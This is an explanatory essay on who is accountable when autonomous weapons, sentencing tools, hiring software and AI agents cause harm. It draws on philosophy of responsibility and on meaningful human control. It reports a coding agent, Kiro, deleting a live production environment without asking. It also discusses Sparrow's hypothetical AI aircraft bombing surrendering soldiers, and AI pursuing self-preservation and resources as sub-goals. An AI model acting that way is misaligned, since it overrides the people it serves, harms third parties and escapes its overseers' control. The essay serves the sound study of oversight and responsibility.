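# Who is accountable for the decisions of autonomous weapons, sentencing algorithms and hiring tools

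## Setting the goal and choosing the action

An automated decision system is a machine or program that chooses an action or recommends one to a person. Armed forces use such systems to find targets and sometimes to fire on them. Courts in the United States set bail and sentences using risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Employers use software that ranks job applicants or rejects them before anyone has read their applications. When one of these decisions harms someone, it is often hard to say who is accountable, because the decision involved both the system and several people: the developer who built it, the deployer (the organisation that put it to use) and the operator who ran it.

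Part of the difficulty is that "autonomous" has two meanings. Some missiles can search an area of sea for enemy warships and pick one to hit, but people decided that the missiles should hit enemy warships. This is autonomy in execution, where the system selects the action or target itself, but people set the goal and the limits. A system with autonomy in intent would set its own goals, or change or add to the ones people gave it. The autonomy of the systems that armies, courts and employers use today is almost wholly in execution. The two kinds are harder to tell apart in AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

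The difference matters for accountability because, if people set the goal, there is at least one human choice to examine after the harm, whichever action the machine picked. If the machine set the goal, that choice is missing, or it was made earlier by whoever built and released a machine that could set its own goals.

### Who supplies which part

A decision can be divided into five parts. The goal is the outcome somebody wants, and the limits rule out certain ways of reaching it. The options are what the system can choose between, the selection is the choice of one of them, and the act is what changes the world. The missile in the table below is the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. According to the legal scholar Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, it carries targeting parameters at launch and then looks for warships within them. The other two columns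 describe typical arrangements, and real ones vary.

| | Anti-ship missile | Sentencing tool | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Commanders: destroy enemy warships | Legislature and court: a fitting sentence. Developer: a prediction of reoffending | Employer: a good worker in the post. Developer: a prediction of who that is |
| Limits | Commanders, through the targeting parameters; the law of armed conflict | Statute, and rules on how a judge may use the score | The employer's requirements; discrimination law |
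| Options | The ships within the parameters | The sentences that statute allows | The people who applied |
| Selection | The missile | The tool produces a score; the judge chooses the sentence | The tool ranks or rejects; a recruiter may choose among the rest |
| Act | The missile strikes | The judge passes sentence | A recruiter, or the software, sends the rejection |

Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, calls a system assistive if it leaves the action to a person and agentic if it acts on a person's behalf. By this definition, the sentencing tool is assistive and the missile is agentic. The hiring tool could be either, depending on its settings. It is assistive if a recruiter reads every application in the order the software suggests, but agentic if the software sends rejections to everyone below a cut-off, possibly without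 anyone having read their applications.

Two of the goals in the table each come from two sources. Developers can't write "a fitting sentence" or "a good worker" into software, so they have to substitute something measurable, such as a new arrest within two years or a resemblance to the people the firm hired before. That substitution is a choice about the goal, and the judge or recruiter may never see it. When the substitute differs from the real aim, the result can look like the machine's own preference. In *Autonomy*, a philosopher's survey of the subject, Wheeler retells a story about a program that "allegedly" learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. Most of the training pictures of enemy tanks had cloudy skies, so the program learned to sort the pictures by their skies. The story may not be true, but it is a useful example. Such a program would have no aims of its own concerning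 clouds, and would only be carrying out a goal that people had specified badly through the pictures they chose.

### The costs behind a threshold

Many systems estimate a probability and act when it passes a threshold. The calculation for choosing the threshold is short, and it shows how much of a decision can be made outside the system.

Let *p* be the probability that the thing the system looks for is really there: that the aircraft is hostile, or that the pedestrian is about to step into the road. Acting when it isn't there is a false positive, with cost C_FP. Failing to act when it is there is a false negative, with cost C_FN. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Then the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and the expected cost of not acting is *p* × C_FN. A system that minimises expected cost acts when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

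*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrong action counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong failure to act as a loss of 4, the probability threshold for acting is 0.2. If the losses are swapped, it is 0.8. Suppose the system puts the probability at 0.5. With the first pair of losses, acting has an expected loss of 0.5 and holding back an expected loss of 2, so the system acts. With the second pair, acting has an expected loss of 2 and holding back 0.5, so it holds back. The sensors, the estimate and the rule for minimising loss are the same in both cases. The decisions differ because the machine applies a threshold that depends on the losses people chose.

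Only the ratio of the costs matters (10 and 40 give the same 0.2), and any cut-off implies a ratio even if nobody writes it down. A manager who sets the cut-off at 0.2 because it "seemed about right" has in effect treated a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. The formula also assumes that the probabilities are accurate. If the software reports 0.5 for events that happen one time in ten, the system will act far too often, even if the costs and the threshold are sensible. Responsibility for that fault lies with whoever built or tested the estimate, who may not be the person who chose the costs.

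People made the same kind of choice before a fatal accident in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Drawing on the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, Chesterman recounts that the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. Wheeler explains that the engineers were worried about false positives, because a car that keeps braking for people standing harmlessly on the pavement is itself a danger. In the terms of the formula, switching a function off amounts to setting a threshold of 1, so that no estimate, however confident, leads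 to the act. This doesn't show that Uber gave no weight to missing a pedestrian, since the company expected the safety driver in the front seat to brake, though the system had no means of alerting her. People decided how to weigh missed pedestrians against needless braking, and they also planned how to handle the consequences.

### From fixed rules to final ends

Systems differ in how much they contribute, and four grades are enough to sort most cases.

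The least autonomous systems follow a fixed rule. A landmine explodes under a certain weight, and its designer chose that response in advance for every occasion. Chesterman puts heat-seeking missiles near this end of the scale too, since they follow a program after launch but aren't selective in any meaningful sense.

At the next level, a system chooses how to reach a goal it has been given, as the anti-ship missile does, or a driverless car that works out its own route to an address. Official scales of autonomy tend to stop at this point. The British Ministry of Defence's scale, which UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* reproduces, has five steps, none of them for a system that defines its own goals. The lowest is human operation, and the highest, "Highly Autonomous", describes a system that makes independent decisions within goals that humans define.

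At the next level up, a system forms intermediate goals. Given a task, it works out sub-tasks that nobody listed and pursues each in turn. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a case from December 2025 in which Amazon assigned its coding agent, Kiro, to fix a defect in a service that reports cloud-computing costs. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the live environment, and did so without asking anyone, causing a 13-hour outage.

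At the top level, a system adopts or changes its final ends, the things it pursues for their own sake. Wheeler calls an agent fully autonomous only if it can form its own plan of life and revise it from experience. He regards such a machine as still fictional, and distinguishes its autonomy from the milder kind found in cars and weapons, to which people have only ceded some control.

Intermediate goals blur the line between execution and intent, which would be sharp if every system followed fixed rules towards given ends. An intermediate goal is a means to the assigned task, but it is also the end that the steps towards it serve. People gave Kiro its final goal, a service without the defect. Kiro itself added the goal of having no production environment, which nobody at Amazon wanted, even briefly, and which a person who had known of it would have forbidden. By the definitions above, this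 is still execution. How close such a case comes to autonomy in intent depends on how far the new goal is from what the person would have expected, how far it breaks a limit, and how long the system keeps pursuing it after the original task has stopped giving a reason to.

Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. *AGI safety from first principles*, an essay on the risks of very capable AI, lists self-preservation, acquiring resources and self-improvement among them. A system might therefore gather resources nobody offered it without any change in its final goal, and the loss to whoever had them would be much the same as if the goal had changed. The essay limits this concern to agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from these intermediate goals, and which pursue them even to extreme outcomes.

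In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) study a client who delegates a task to a contractor, which may be software. In closed delegation, the client specifies the whole task and expects the contractor only to carry it out. In open delegation, the client specifies only a result, and the contractor must also find and choose a plan. They think some openness is unavoidable, because the client lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge that the job needs.

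The contractor can do exactly what the client asked, do more than that, or reach the requested result by another route. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call hyper-critical help, it serves an interest that the client had overlooked, without performing the delegated action or fully achieving the delegated result. It is debatable whether this is obedience, because the contractor is working for the client but has replaced the client's stated goal with its own reading of the client's good. They set aside contractors with private goals, so all of these cases involve agents that are trying to help.

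People decide how much a system may choose for itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which sorts agents into five levels, treats the level as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capability. Designers can require close approval for a highly capable agent or let a crude one run unattended.

### Older versions of the distinction

"Autonomy in execution" and "autonomy in intent" are convenient labels rather than established terms, but the idea behind them is older. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, separated executive from motivational autonomy and argued that autonomy is relational, meaning that a thing is autonomous from something or someone. His later lecture slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011), specify that X is autonomous from Y in a given context and with respect to a given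 goal. An agent with executive autonomy achieves the goal by itself, while one with motivational autonomy has goals of its own, which he considers the deep form. The relational reading is useful when investigating an accident. A missile in flight may be autonomous from the officer who launched it but not at all from the engineers who wrote its target library, and "the weapon was autonomous" leaves out its dependence on the engineers.

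In the slides, Castelfranchi also sorts goals by where they come from. Some are inborn or installed by a designer. An agent learns others, and he allows that something it first pursued as a means can become an end. Planning produces further goals as steps. An agent can also adopt goals from others, as when it follows an order. He distinguishes adoption from having a goal written in from outside, because an agent that adopts an order could have violated it and needs a motive for complying. A soldier and a missile may receive the same target from the same commander, but only the soldier adopts it, which is a large part of why a soldier can be blamed for obeying.

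*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) distinguishes agents from autonomous agents in a specification language built on set theory. An object is a set of possible actions and a set of attributes. An agent is an object with at least one goal. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can generate goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might generate the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno treat autonomy as all or nothing. They include motivations to avoid a regress, because if every agent got its goals from another agent, the goals would have no origin.

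Their own example shows how hard that is to maintain. They imagine a factory robot motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation, which normally fits tyres to cars but sets itself the goal of recharging when its power runs low. They count it as autonomous because nobody imposed the recharging goal. But "achievement" here just means fitting tyres, and somebody must have decided that. On the four grades, the robot forms intermediate goals under ends that its designers installed. Wheeler's graded picture, which builds on the philosopher Margaret Boden's work, suits such cases better. Boden measures a system's autonomy by how far its own history has shaped its behaviour, how far its controlling mechanisms arise internally, and how far it can reflect on them and change them.

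A more basic question is what it takes for a machine to have a goal at all. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that ascribing beliefs and goals to a thing is a strategy for predicting it. We treat a chess computer as wanting to win because this predicts its moves far better than tracing its circuits would, and on Dennett's view no further hidden fact decides whether it "really" wants to. Luck and d'Inverno are more permissive still. They count a cup that holds someone's coffee as that person's agent, though they add that the cup satisfies the goal without possessing it. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, is stricter and distinguishes behaviour that only serves a function from behaviour regulated by a represented goal.

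The dispute matters less for accountability than one might expect. Suppose Dennett is right that "the missile is trying to hit the ship" is true because it predicts well. The statement predicts equally well whether the goal came from a commander or from the missile's own workings, so it cannot establish who supplied the goal. Some researchers have proposed formal tests for whether a system intends an outcome. These go a step further than prediction, but where the goal came from must still be investigated separately.

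Article 36's *Lords AI committee* reports that the British government used to define autonomous weapons as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and that a House of Lords committee called this clearly out of step with other countries. Under that definition, the machine would have to understand its commander's intent. The American definition, which Chesterman quotes, requires autonomy only in execution, meaning that the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by a human operator.

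Chesterman instead sorts autonomous systems by the problems they raise. With driverless cars, the problem is managing risk. With weapons, it is whether a machine should make certain decisions at all, however well it performs. With algorithms that public bodies use to decide people's rights, it is whether the decision is legitimate. A machine that only carried out goals set by humans could raise all three problems, which is a reason to look beyond who set the goal. For example, a prison sentence may follow from a goal that a legislature chose and still lack a justification that the prisoner can contest.

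### Answering for a decision

The question "Who is responsible?" can be about accountability, moral responsibility or liability. Accountability means having to explain a decision to a court, a superior or the public, and to bear its consequences. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise, and philosophers usually require knowledge and control for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and only some kinds require intent or fault. A minister who resigns over a blunder in a department she barely knew is accountable for it but bears little moral responsibility.

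Jake Moffatt relied on advice about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The advice was wrong, and the airline refused to honour it. Medsker and Virmani recount that Air Canada argued the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. The tribunal held the company liable although no employee had told Moffatt anything untrue, and it did not need to determine the chatbot's goal.

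Medsker and Virmani conclude that when a machine seems to decide, it is always carrying out objectives, constraints and permissions that people chose. This is a sound guide to where an investigator should look. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, the main case in Johnson and Verdicchio's *AI, Agency and Responsibility* (2019), has the same structure. Software was essential to the wrongdoing, and they describe what happened by combining the causal agency of the artefact with the intentional agency of the humans. But tracing an outcome back to people doesn't show that any of them knew or intended what would follow. The engineer whose permissions let Kiro delete an environment didn't choose the deletion. Some philosophers argue that when every human contribution is that remote, nobody can fairly be blamed, and they call this a responsibility gap. Even if they are right, somebody can still be accountable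 or liable, because neither accountability nor liability always depends on blame.

Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error", saying the engineer's permissions were too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that no human could have prevented the failure. That seems too strong. No one could have interrupted the agent once it had started, but narrower permissions, which they recommend, would have stopped it from starting. The better complaint is that by calling this user error, Amazon singles out one engineer and leaves out whoever decided what permissions an agent should inherit.

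### In, on and out of the loop

Authorisation is a person's permission for a system to decide or act, given either once in advance or case by case. A person "in the loop" approves each action, like a drone operator who sees a suggested target and decides whether to fire. A person "on the loop" supervises the system and can stop it. When people are "out of the loop", no one approves the system's actions or supervises it. These positions are independent of the four grades. A landmine follows a fixed rule with everyone out of the loop, and an AI agent that invents its own sub-tasks can still have a person approving each one.

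Assigning a person to approve or supervise a machine's actions does not guarantee control, which is why much of the argument about weapons is now about "meaningful human control", a standard with several competing definitions. Approval is most directly threatened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. After several hundred sound recommendations, the person approving them only glances at the next. Supervision has a related weakness, because people stop watching. Chesterman, drawing on research by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, notes that people whose hands are off the wheel are unlikely to stay attentive for long. The safety driver in the Uber test car was supposed to monitor the road throughout, but police concluded that the driver had most likely been watching a video for the twenty minutes before the crash. Several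 carmakers have announced that they will skip the stage of automation at which the driver may look away but must take over on request.

Medsker and Virmani describe what an approver needs for approval to be worth having. The system should show why it proposes the action, what data it used and whether anyone can undo the result. The approver must have time to consider this before the system acts. The power to refuse must also be built into the system, because a policy document alone cannot stop a program that has permission to proceed. They think most workplaces offer none of this, and that the review step often protects the organisation by supplying somebody to blame. Amazon required two people to approve changes, but it had designed the rule for human engineers and had never extended it to an agent's actions.

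## A thought experiment: a robot aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) imagines a military aircraft flown by an artificial intelligence, with nobody on board. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. The AI hasn't mistaken its target or misread its orders. It has reasons for the attack, though none that could justify it. Perhaps guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or the bombing will frighten other enemy troops, or the AI wants revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge at once, and the paper uses the case to ask whom a court should try when the pilot is a machine.

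Sparrow, a philosopher, argued that nobody could fairly be tried in the pilot's place, and that it would therefore be wrong to send such aircraft to war. He was extending an older, simpler argument about civilian machines that applies well beyond weapons.

### Machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) began with the usual condition that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts, be free to decide and have alternatives to choose from. With ordinary machines, who has control depends on the operating manual. The manufacturer specifies in it how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and takes responsibility for them. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles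 aren't supposed to explode.

Matthias thinks that learning breaks this arrangement. He imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses this record to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias makes the same point with two other examples. A lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor during an important meeting. A robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child.

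Matthias gives two technical reasons why better engineering wouldn't help. A neural network stores what it has learned across the strengths of its connections, so engineers can test its behaviour but can't look up what it has learned or failed to learn. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error in the place where it works, so some errors are part of the design. Matthias concludes that, for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to bear responsibility, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He doesn't consider giving up the machines realistic.

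Matthias's argument assumes that a person who can't predict what a machine will do in a particular case doesn't control it in the way that responsibility requires. But people can also control how much risk they create. Matthias partly admits this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer of the lift might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as a different point. He also discusses a program for diagnosing lung cancer, whose designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. He argues that the programmer can't justly answer for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits. Somebody still chose that balance of errors and can explain the choice to a patient, even if perhaps nobody deserves blame for the false alarm.

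In 2023, Matthias told The Irish Times that closing the gap would mean taking on the big technology firms and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This differs from his 2004 complaint, because people who can afford to ignore rules do have control but escape the consequences.

### Nobody left to try

Sparrow needs a further principle about war to get from the claim that nobody is responsible for what a weapon does to the conclusion that the weapon is immoral. The principle is that someone must be able to answer for the deaths of the enemies an army kills. He says that an army that fights without meeting this condition treats its enemy like vermin, and that the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen, and the principle excludes only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He counts anti-personnel mines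 among them.

Sparrow then considers who might be responsible for the bombing. The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the air force that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the air force accepted that risk. Sparrow puts more weight on the machine's ability to learn. If it can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, he thinks blaming them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

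Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, and Sparrow says the same would be true of the robot aircraft if autonomy meant only that a weapon is hard to predict. But he thinks orders influence what an autonomous machine does without determining it, so an officer who stood trial would risk punishment for a decision she didn't control.

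The remaining candidate is the aircraft itself. For Sparrow, holding something responsible means treating it as something that can properly be punished, and punishment has to make the offender suffer. The air force could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this wouldn't satisfy anyone's sense of justice unless people could believe that the robot was suffering and feel sorry for it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be no point in sending it instead of a soldier.

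Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who makes real decisions but doesn't understand them well enough to deserve punishment. His argument needs all of the following to be true:

- An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it typically causes.
- Nobody else is responsible for what an agent does autonomously.
- Only something that can suffer punishment can be responsible.
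- The aircraft is autonomous enough to relieve people of responsibility, but can't suffer in the way punishment requires.

The claim that punishment requires feeling is open to doubt, since courts fine companies, which feel nothing. Rejecting it wouldn't help much, though, because a court that convicted the aircraft would still owe the soldiers' relatives an explanation of why anyone had sent it. Most of the debate is about whether the machine's autonomy relieves the people who built and launched it of responsibility.

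### Choosing means and choosing ends

Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments require different kinds of autonomy. Matthias's lift has no ends of its own, because it reduces waiting times as its makers intended. If his argument works, it works even for machines that choose only the means. Because of what Sparrow conceded about artillery, his argument requires autonomy in intent. He defines autonomous agents as those whose actions originate in them and reflect their ends, and adds that fully autonomous agents have in some sense chosen those ends.

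The motives Sparrow suggests for the bombing don't all fit that definition. If the aircraft kills the prisoners because guarding them would slow the campaign, it is pursuing victory, a goal people gave it, by means they would have forbidden. Amazon's coding agent did something similar when it deleted a live environment to fix a defect. If the aircraft kills them out of revenge, the goal is its own. Sparrow treats the motives as interchangeable, but only revenge clearly shows the autonomy his argument requires.

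Looser definitions of autonomy hide the difference. According to *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a commentary from the technology think tank IEET, the credibility of the gap depends on how autonomous robots really are. The commentary quotes the legal scholar Jain, who calls a robot strongly autonomous if it can act for reasons internal to it and in the light of its own experience. A lift whose settings come from months of traffic in one building could almost meet this definition, even though it sounds like a description of a person.

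Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, suggest that responsibility depends on whether a system can decide on its own ends. If programmers fixed the ends and the system can't revise them, its makers and operators keep enough influence to remain responsible. Sparrow agrees about the weapons of his own time, which he considers comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. His argument, on its most favorable reading, therefore applies to machines that armies don't yet have. It may not succeed even for those, because somebody would have decided to arm a machine capable of revenge.

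### Answering for a risk

Simpson and Müller make this point with Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around northern Uganda, armed them and sent them out to kill. Simpson and Müller see no gap in responsibility for those deaths, because Joseph Kony, who led the group, and his adult lieutenants are responsible. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it properly is at least negligent, even if that person is nearly competent.

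They accept that such gaps exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents couldn't reasonably have foreseen the killing, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But an air force prepares its aircraft to kill, and no adult had prepared those boys to do so.

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, supports the same conclusion. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, notes that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using a weapon, but doesn't require the weapon itself to have intent. Filler infers that nobody can lawfully or ethically use a system whose behaviour is too hard to understand in the circumstances, and that the chain of command is culpable if it authorises such use. Filler therefore thinks the commander was wrong to launch the aircraft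 because it was unpredictable, whereas Matthias thinks unpredictability removes responsibility.

Other critics argue that the officer did have control, because she could have prevented the bombing by keeping the aircraft on the ground. She couldn't choose which column it would attack, but an artillery officer can't choose where a stray shell lands either. This reply works only if she had a real choice. If her superiors ordered the launch, or if refusing would have caused as much harm, we have to look for a responsible person higher in the chain of command.

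The officer is responsible for taking a gamble, not for murdering prisoners, and the gamble may have been reasonable. Simpson and Müller deal with that possibility through what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system is required to have. Suppose engineers build a bridge to carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineers put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and probably the inspector is too. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, nobody may have done anything wrong, because making every bridge strong enough for such a flood would use money that could do more good elsewhere.

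Simpson and Müller argue that weapons should have a tolerance level too. They say a weapon must expose the other side's non-combatants to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that this risk must be as low as the technology allows. Suppose a weapon meets both conditions and still attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. They hold that nobody need be blameworthy for those deaths, though somebody may still be responsible and owe compensation. They admit that this leaves a gap in blame but deny that it makes the weapon impermissible.

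An obvious objection is that a country using robots protects its own soldiers but leaves the other country's civilians in danger from the machines. Simpson and Müller compare those civilians to villagers living below a new dam. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods it prevents. They think unequal risk is acceptable if everyone's risk falls and no equal arrangement is available. Whether robots would lower the risk is an empirical question, and they cite experts on both sides.

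One weakness of comparing Sparrow's aircraft to a bridge is that floods are random, whereas an aircraft that kills prisoners to save on guards would do so whenever its calculation gave the same result. Its overall record could still be better than that of human troops, because it never panicked and rarely misidentified a target. A low average rate of wrongful deaths can therefore hide what is in effect a policy of killing prisoners. The tolerance level would have to include separate limits for different kinds of wrongful killing, as well as a limit on the total.

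### Several gaps, and volunteers to fill them

Some philosophers doubt that there is a special problem here. Daniel Tigard denies that technology opens a distinctive gap in responsibility, and Peter Königs asks what would be so bad about one. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes Königs's position as deflationist, meaning that existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty remains. Matthias provides some support for this view. He says that when bad visibility and slow radio signals cause a remote operator to lose a rover, nobody is responsible and society shares the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance. That approach is sensible for a lost rover but less convincing for a massacre of prisoners, because money isn't the main thing their relatives want.

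Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also reject the responsibility gap. In their view, either nobody is to blame for the harm or somebody involved earlier, such as a designer or a regulator, is indirectly to blame. They think there can instead be a lack of control, because a machine may be riskier than it ought to be. This moves attention from the trial to the period before the launch, when somebody can still reduce the risk.

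John Danaher's "retribution gap" is harder to dismiss. When someone is wronged, people want to see a wrongdoer punished. A robot isn't a fit target, and the people around it may not deserve punishment. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that this gap may be part of why people find autonomous weapons so odious. Compensation doesn't satisfy the desire for punishment, and an air force under pressure might satisfy it unfairly by court-martialling whichever officer was nearest.

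Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps, and Sparrow's aircraft could produce all of them. A culpability gap arises if nobody deserves blame for the bombing. A gap in moral accountability arises if the people involved can't understand or explain what they took part in, and one in public accountability arises if citizens can't get an explanation from the air force. A gap in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm, arises if the engineers and officers didn't recognise that duty or couldn't carry it out. These gaps need different remedies. Convicting the officer would not explain the bombing to the public, while a full record of the aircraft's decisions might explain much of it without showing that anyone was to blame. Filler points out, however, that such a record can also supply the evidence against a commander.

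Another proposal is for somebody to agree to answer for the machine. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, imagine an office whose holder accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of the position. Maximilian Kiener has argued that people can take responsibility for a machine's actions by choosing to. Trystan Goetze relies less on choice. He thinks developers are "morally entangled" with what they make and may have to answer for it vicariously, much as parents apologise for a window their child broke.

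Sparrow's worry about punishing people for things they couldn't control still applies if the volunteer goes to prison. It has less force if answering for the machine means giving explanations and making amends. Baum, Kiener and colleagues call this strict moral answerability in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). The person who deploys a system owes the people it affects an account of her reasons, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. This seems right, and it doesn't require anyone to volunteer, which is useful in an army because a junior officer may not be free to refuse. But explaining a massacre isn't a punishment for it, so the retribution gap remains.

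### Meaningful human control

All of these replies deal with what happens after the bombing. Around 2013, Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for something that should be in place beforehand. It reasoned that almost nobody would accept a machine using force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts her isn't really in control either. It used the word "meaningful" to stand for whatever that person lacks.

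In 2018 Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which Baum and colleagues restate. The first, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to vary systematically with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, this person must also recognise that responsibility as their own.

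Applying tracking to Sparrow's aircraft requires deciding whose reasons count. Suppose they are those of an officer who means to obey the law, and who therefore has a reason to attack soldiers while they are fighting and to spare them once they surrender. The aircraft would bomb the column if it were still fighting, and it also bombs the column when it has detected the surrender, so its behaviour doesn't change when the officer's reasons do.

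Whether the aircraft tracks the officer's reasons depends on its overall pattern of behavior, so a single failure doesn't rule it out. An aircraft that spared surrendering soldiers in thousands of encounters and then missed a white flag because of a sensor fault would still track those reasons quite well. One that kills prisoners whenever guards are scarce doesn't track them, even if guards have rarely been scarce so far. To tell the two apart, testers would have to put the aircraft through simulated surrenders while varying conditions that might change its behavior, such as the number of guards or recent losses.

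Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to the action, from distal ones, such as long-term plans and values. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that brakes, merges and yields perfectly but ignores its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. If Sparrow's aircraft kills the prisoners to speed up the campaign, it serves the officer's immediate aim of defeating the enemy but violates her broader commitment to fight lawfully. If it kills them for revenge, it responds to none of her reasons.

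Tracking alone doesn't make a system's behaviour good. If the officer wanted the prisoners dead and the aircraft killed them for that reason, it would be tracking her reasons perfectly, and she would be a war criminal. The aircraft would still count as out of control only if the law, or the society that made it, were among the sources of relevant reasons. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the original account leaves open whose reasons a system should track, and which ones.

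Tracing means examining the people behind the flight one by one. The programmers understand the learning method, but in Sparrow's story they couldn't predict what it would produce, so their understanding may fall short. Responsibility traces to the officer if she had read test results showing that the aircraft sometimes attacks people who surrender, and knew that the decision to launch was hers. If her superiors gave her a weapon that she had no training to understand, responsibility doesn't trace to her, and the superiors are the next people to examine. If nobody at any level understood the aircraft well enough, tracing fails and there is a gap, but the gap comes from the decision to use the aircraft anyway.

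If an officer knowingly launches an aircraft that ignores surrender, the weapon meets the tracing condition but not the tracking condition. It therefore isn't under meaningful human control, even though someone can answer for what it does. Sparrow's prohibition would become a test that a particular weapon, with a particular crew, passes or fails before takeoff.

### Vagueness, speed and command

Critics often complain that "meaningful human control" is too vague to be useful. Two people can both demand it while one wants a human to approve every strike and the other wants only careful testing. The two conditions narrow the meaning, but "relevant reasons" can still be interpreted in many ways.

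One reply to the complaint is to try measuring it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 24 people in a driving simulator. In each automated trial, the car failed without warning to detect a motorcyclist and would have hit him unless the driver steered away. In one mode, the driver and the automation steered together, each applying force to the wheel. In the other, the driver took over completely by turning the wheel hard enough. Afterwards the drivers rated how far they had felt in control, responsible for what happened, and understood by the car in their intentions. The more the automation's steering had conflicted with their own, the less they felt understood.

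George and colleagues present this as preliminary evidence for their method because all the drivers came from one university and were between 23 and 36 years old. A bigger limitation is that the ratings measure how much control people felt they had, and a driver can feel fully in control of a car that is about to hit a motorcyclist. Still, researchers can measure part of what the concept covers, and a weapon's response to simulated surrenders should be easier to measure than a feeling.

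Speed is a more serious difficulty. The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that people can keep meaningful control of a system that works much faster than they can judge its actions. Sparrow expected the same problem in 2007. He argued that air combat already leaves pilots little time, and that a machine that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. The radio link used for approval is also an obvious target for enemy jamming. He added that keeping a human in charge of the final decision may not be enough, because a pilot who fires based on a computer's display is relying on decisions the computer has already made.

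Baum and colleagues would move the human judgement earlier. Before the system acts, the person in charge writes down rules, values and limits, along with the conditions under which it must stop and hand over to a human. She then inspects the results and revises the rules. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour, but the method could apply to the aircraft. It might have a rule against attacking anyone who shows signs of surrender, and an instruction to break off when the signs are unclear. No one would need to intervene in the seconds before an attack. The method assumes that the aircraft will follow the rules once it is in the air. That is reasonable for a machine that chooses only how to carry out its orders, but the method would not help with the machine Sparrow had in mind, whose orders don't determine what it does.

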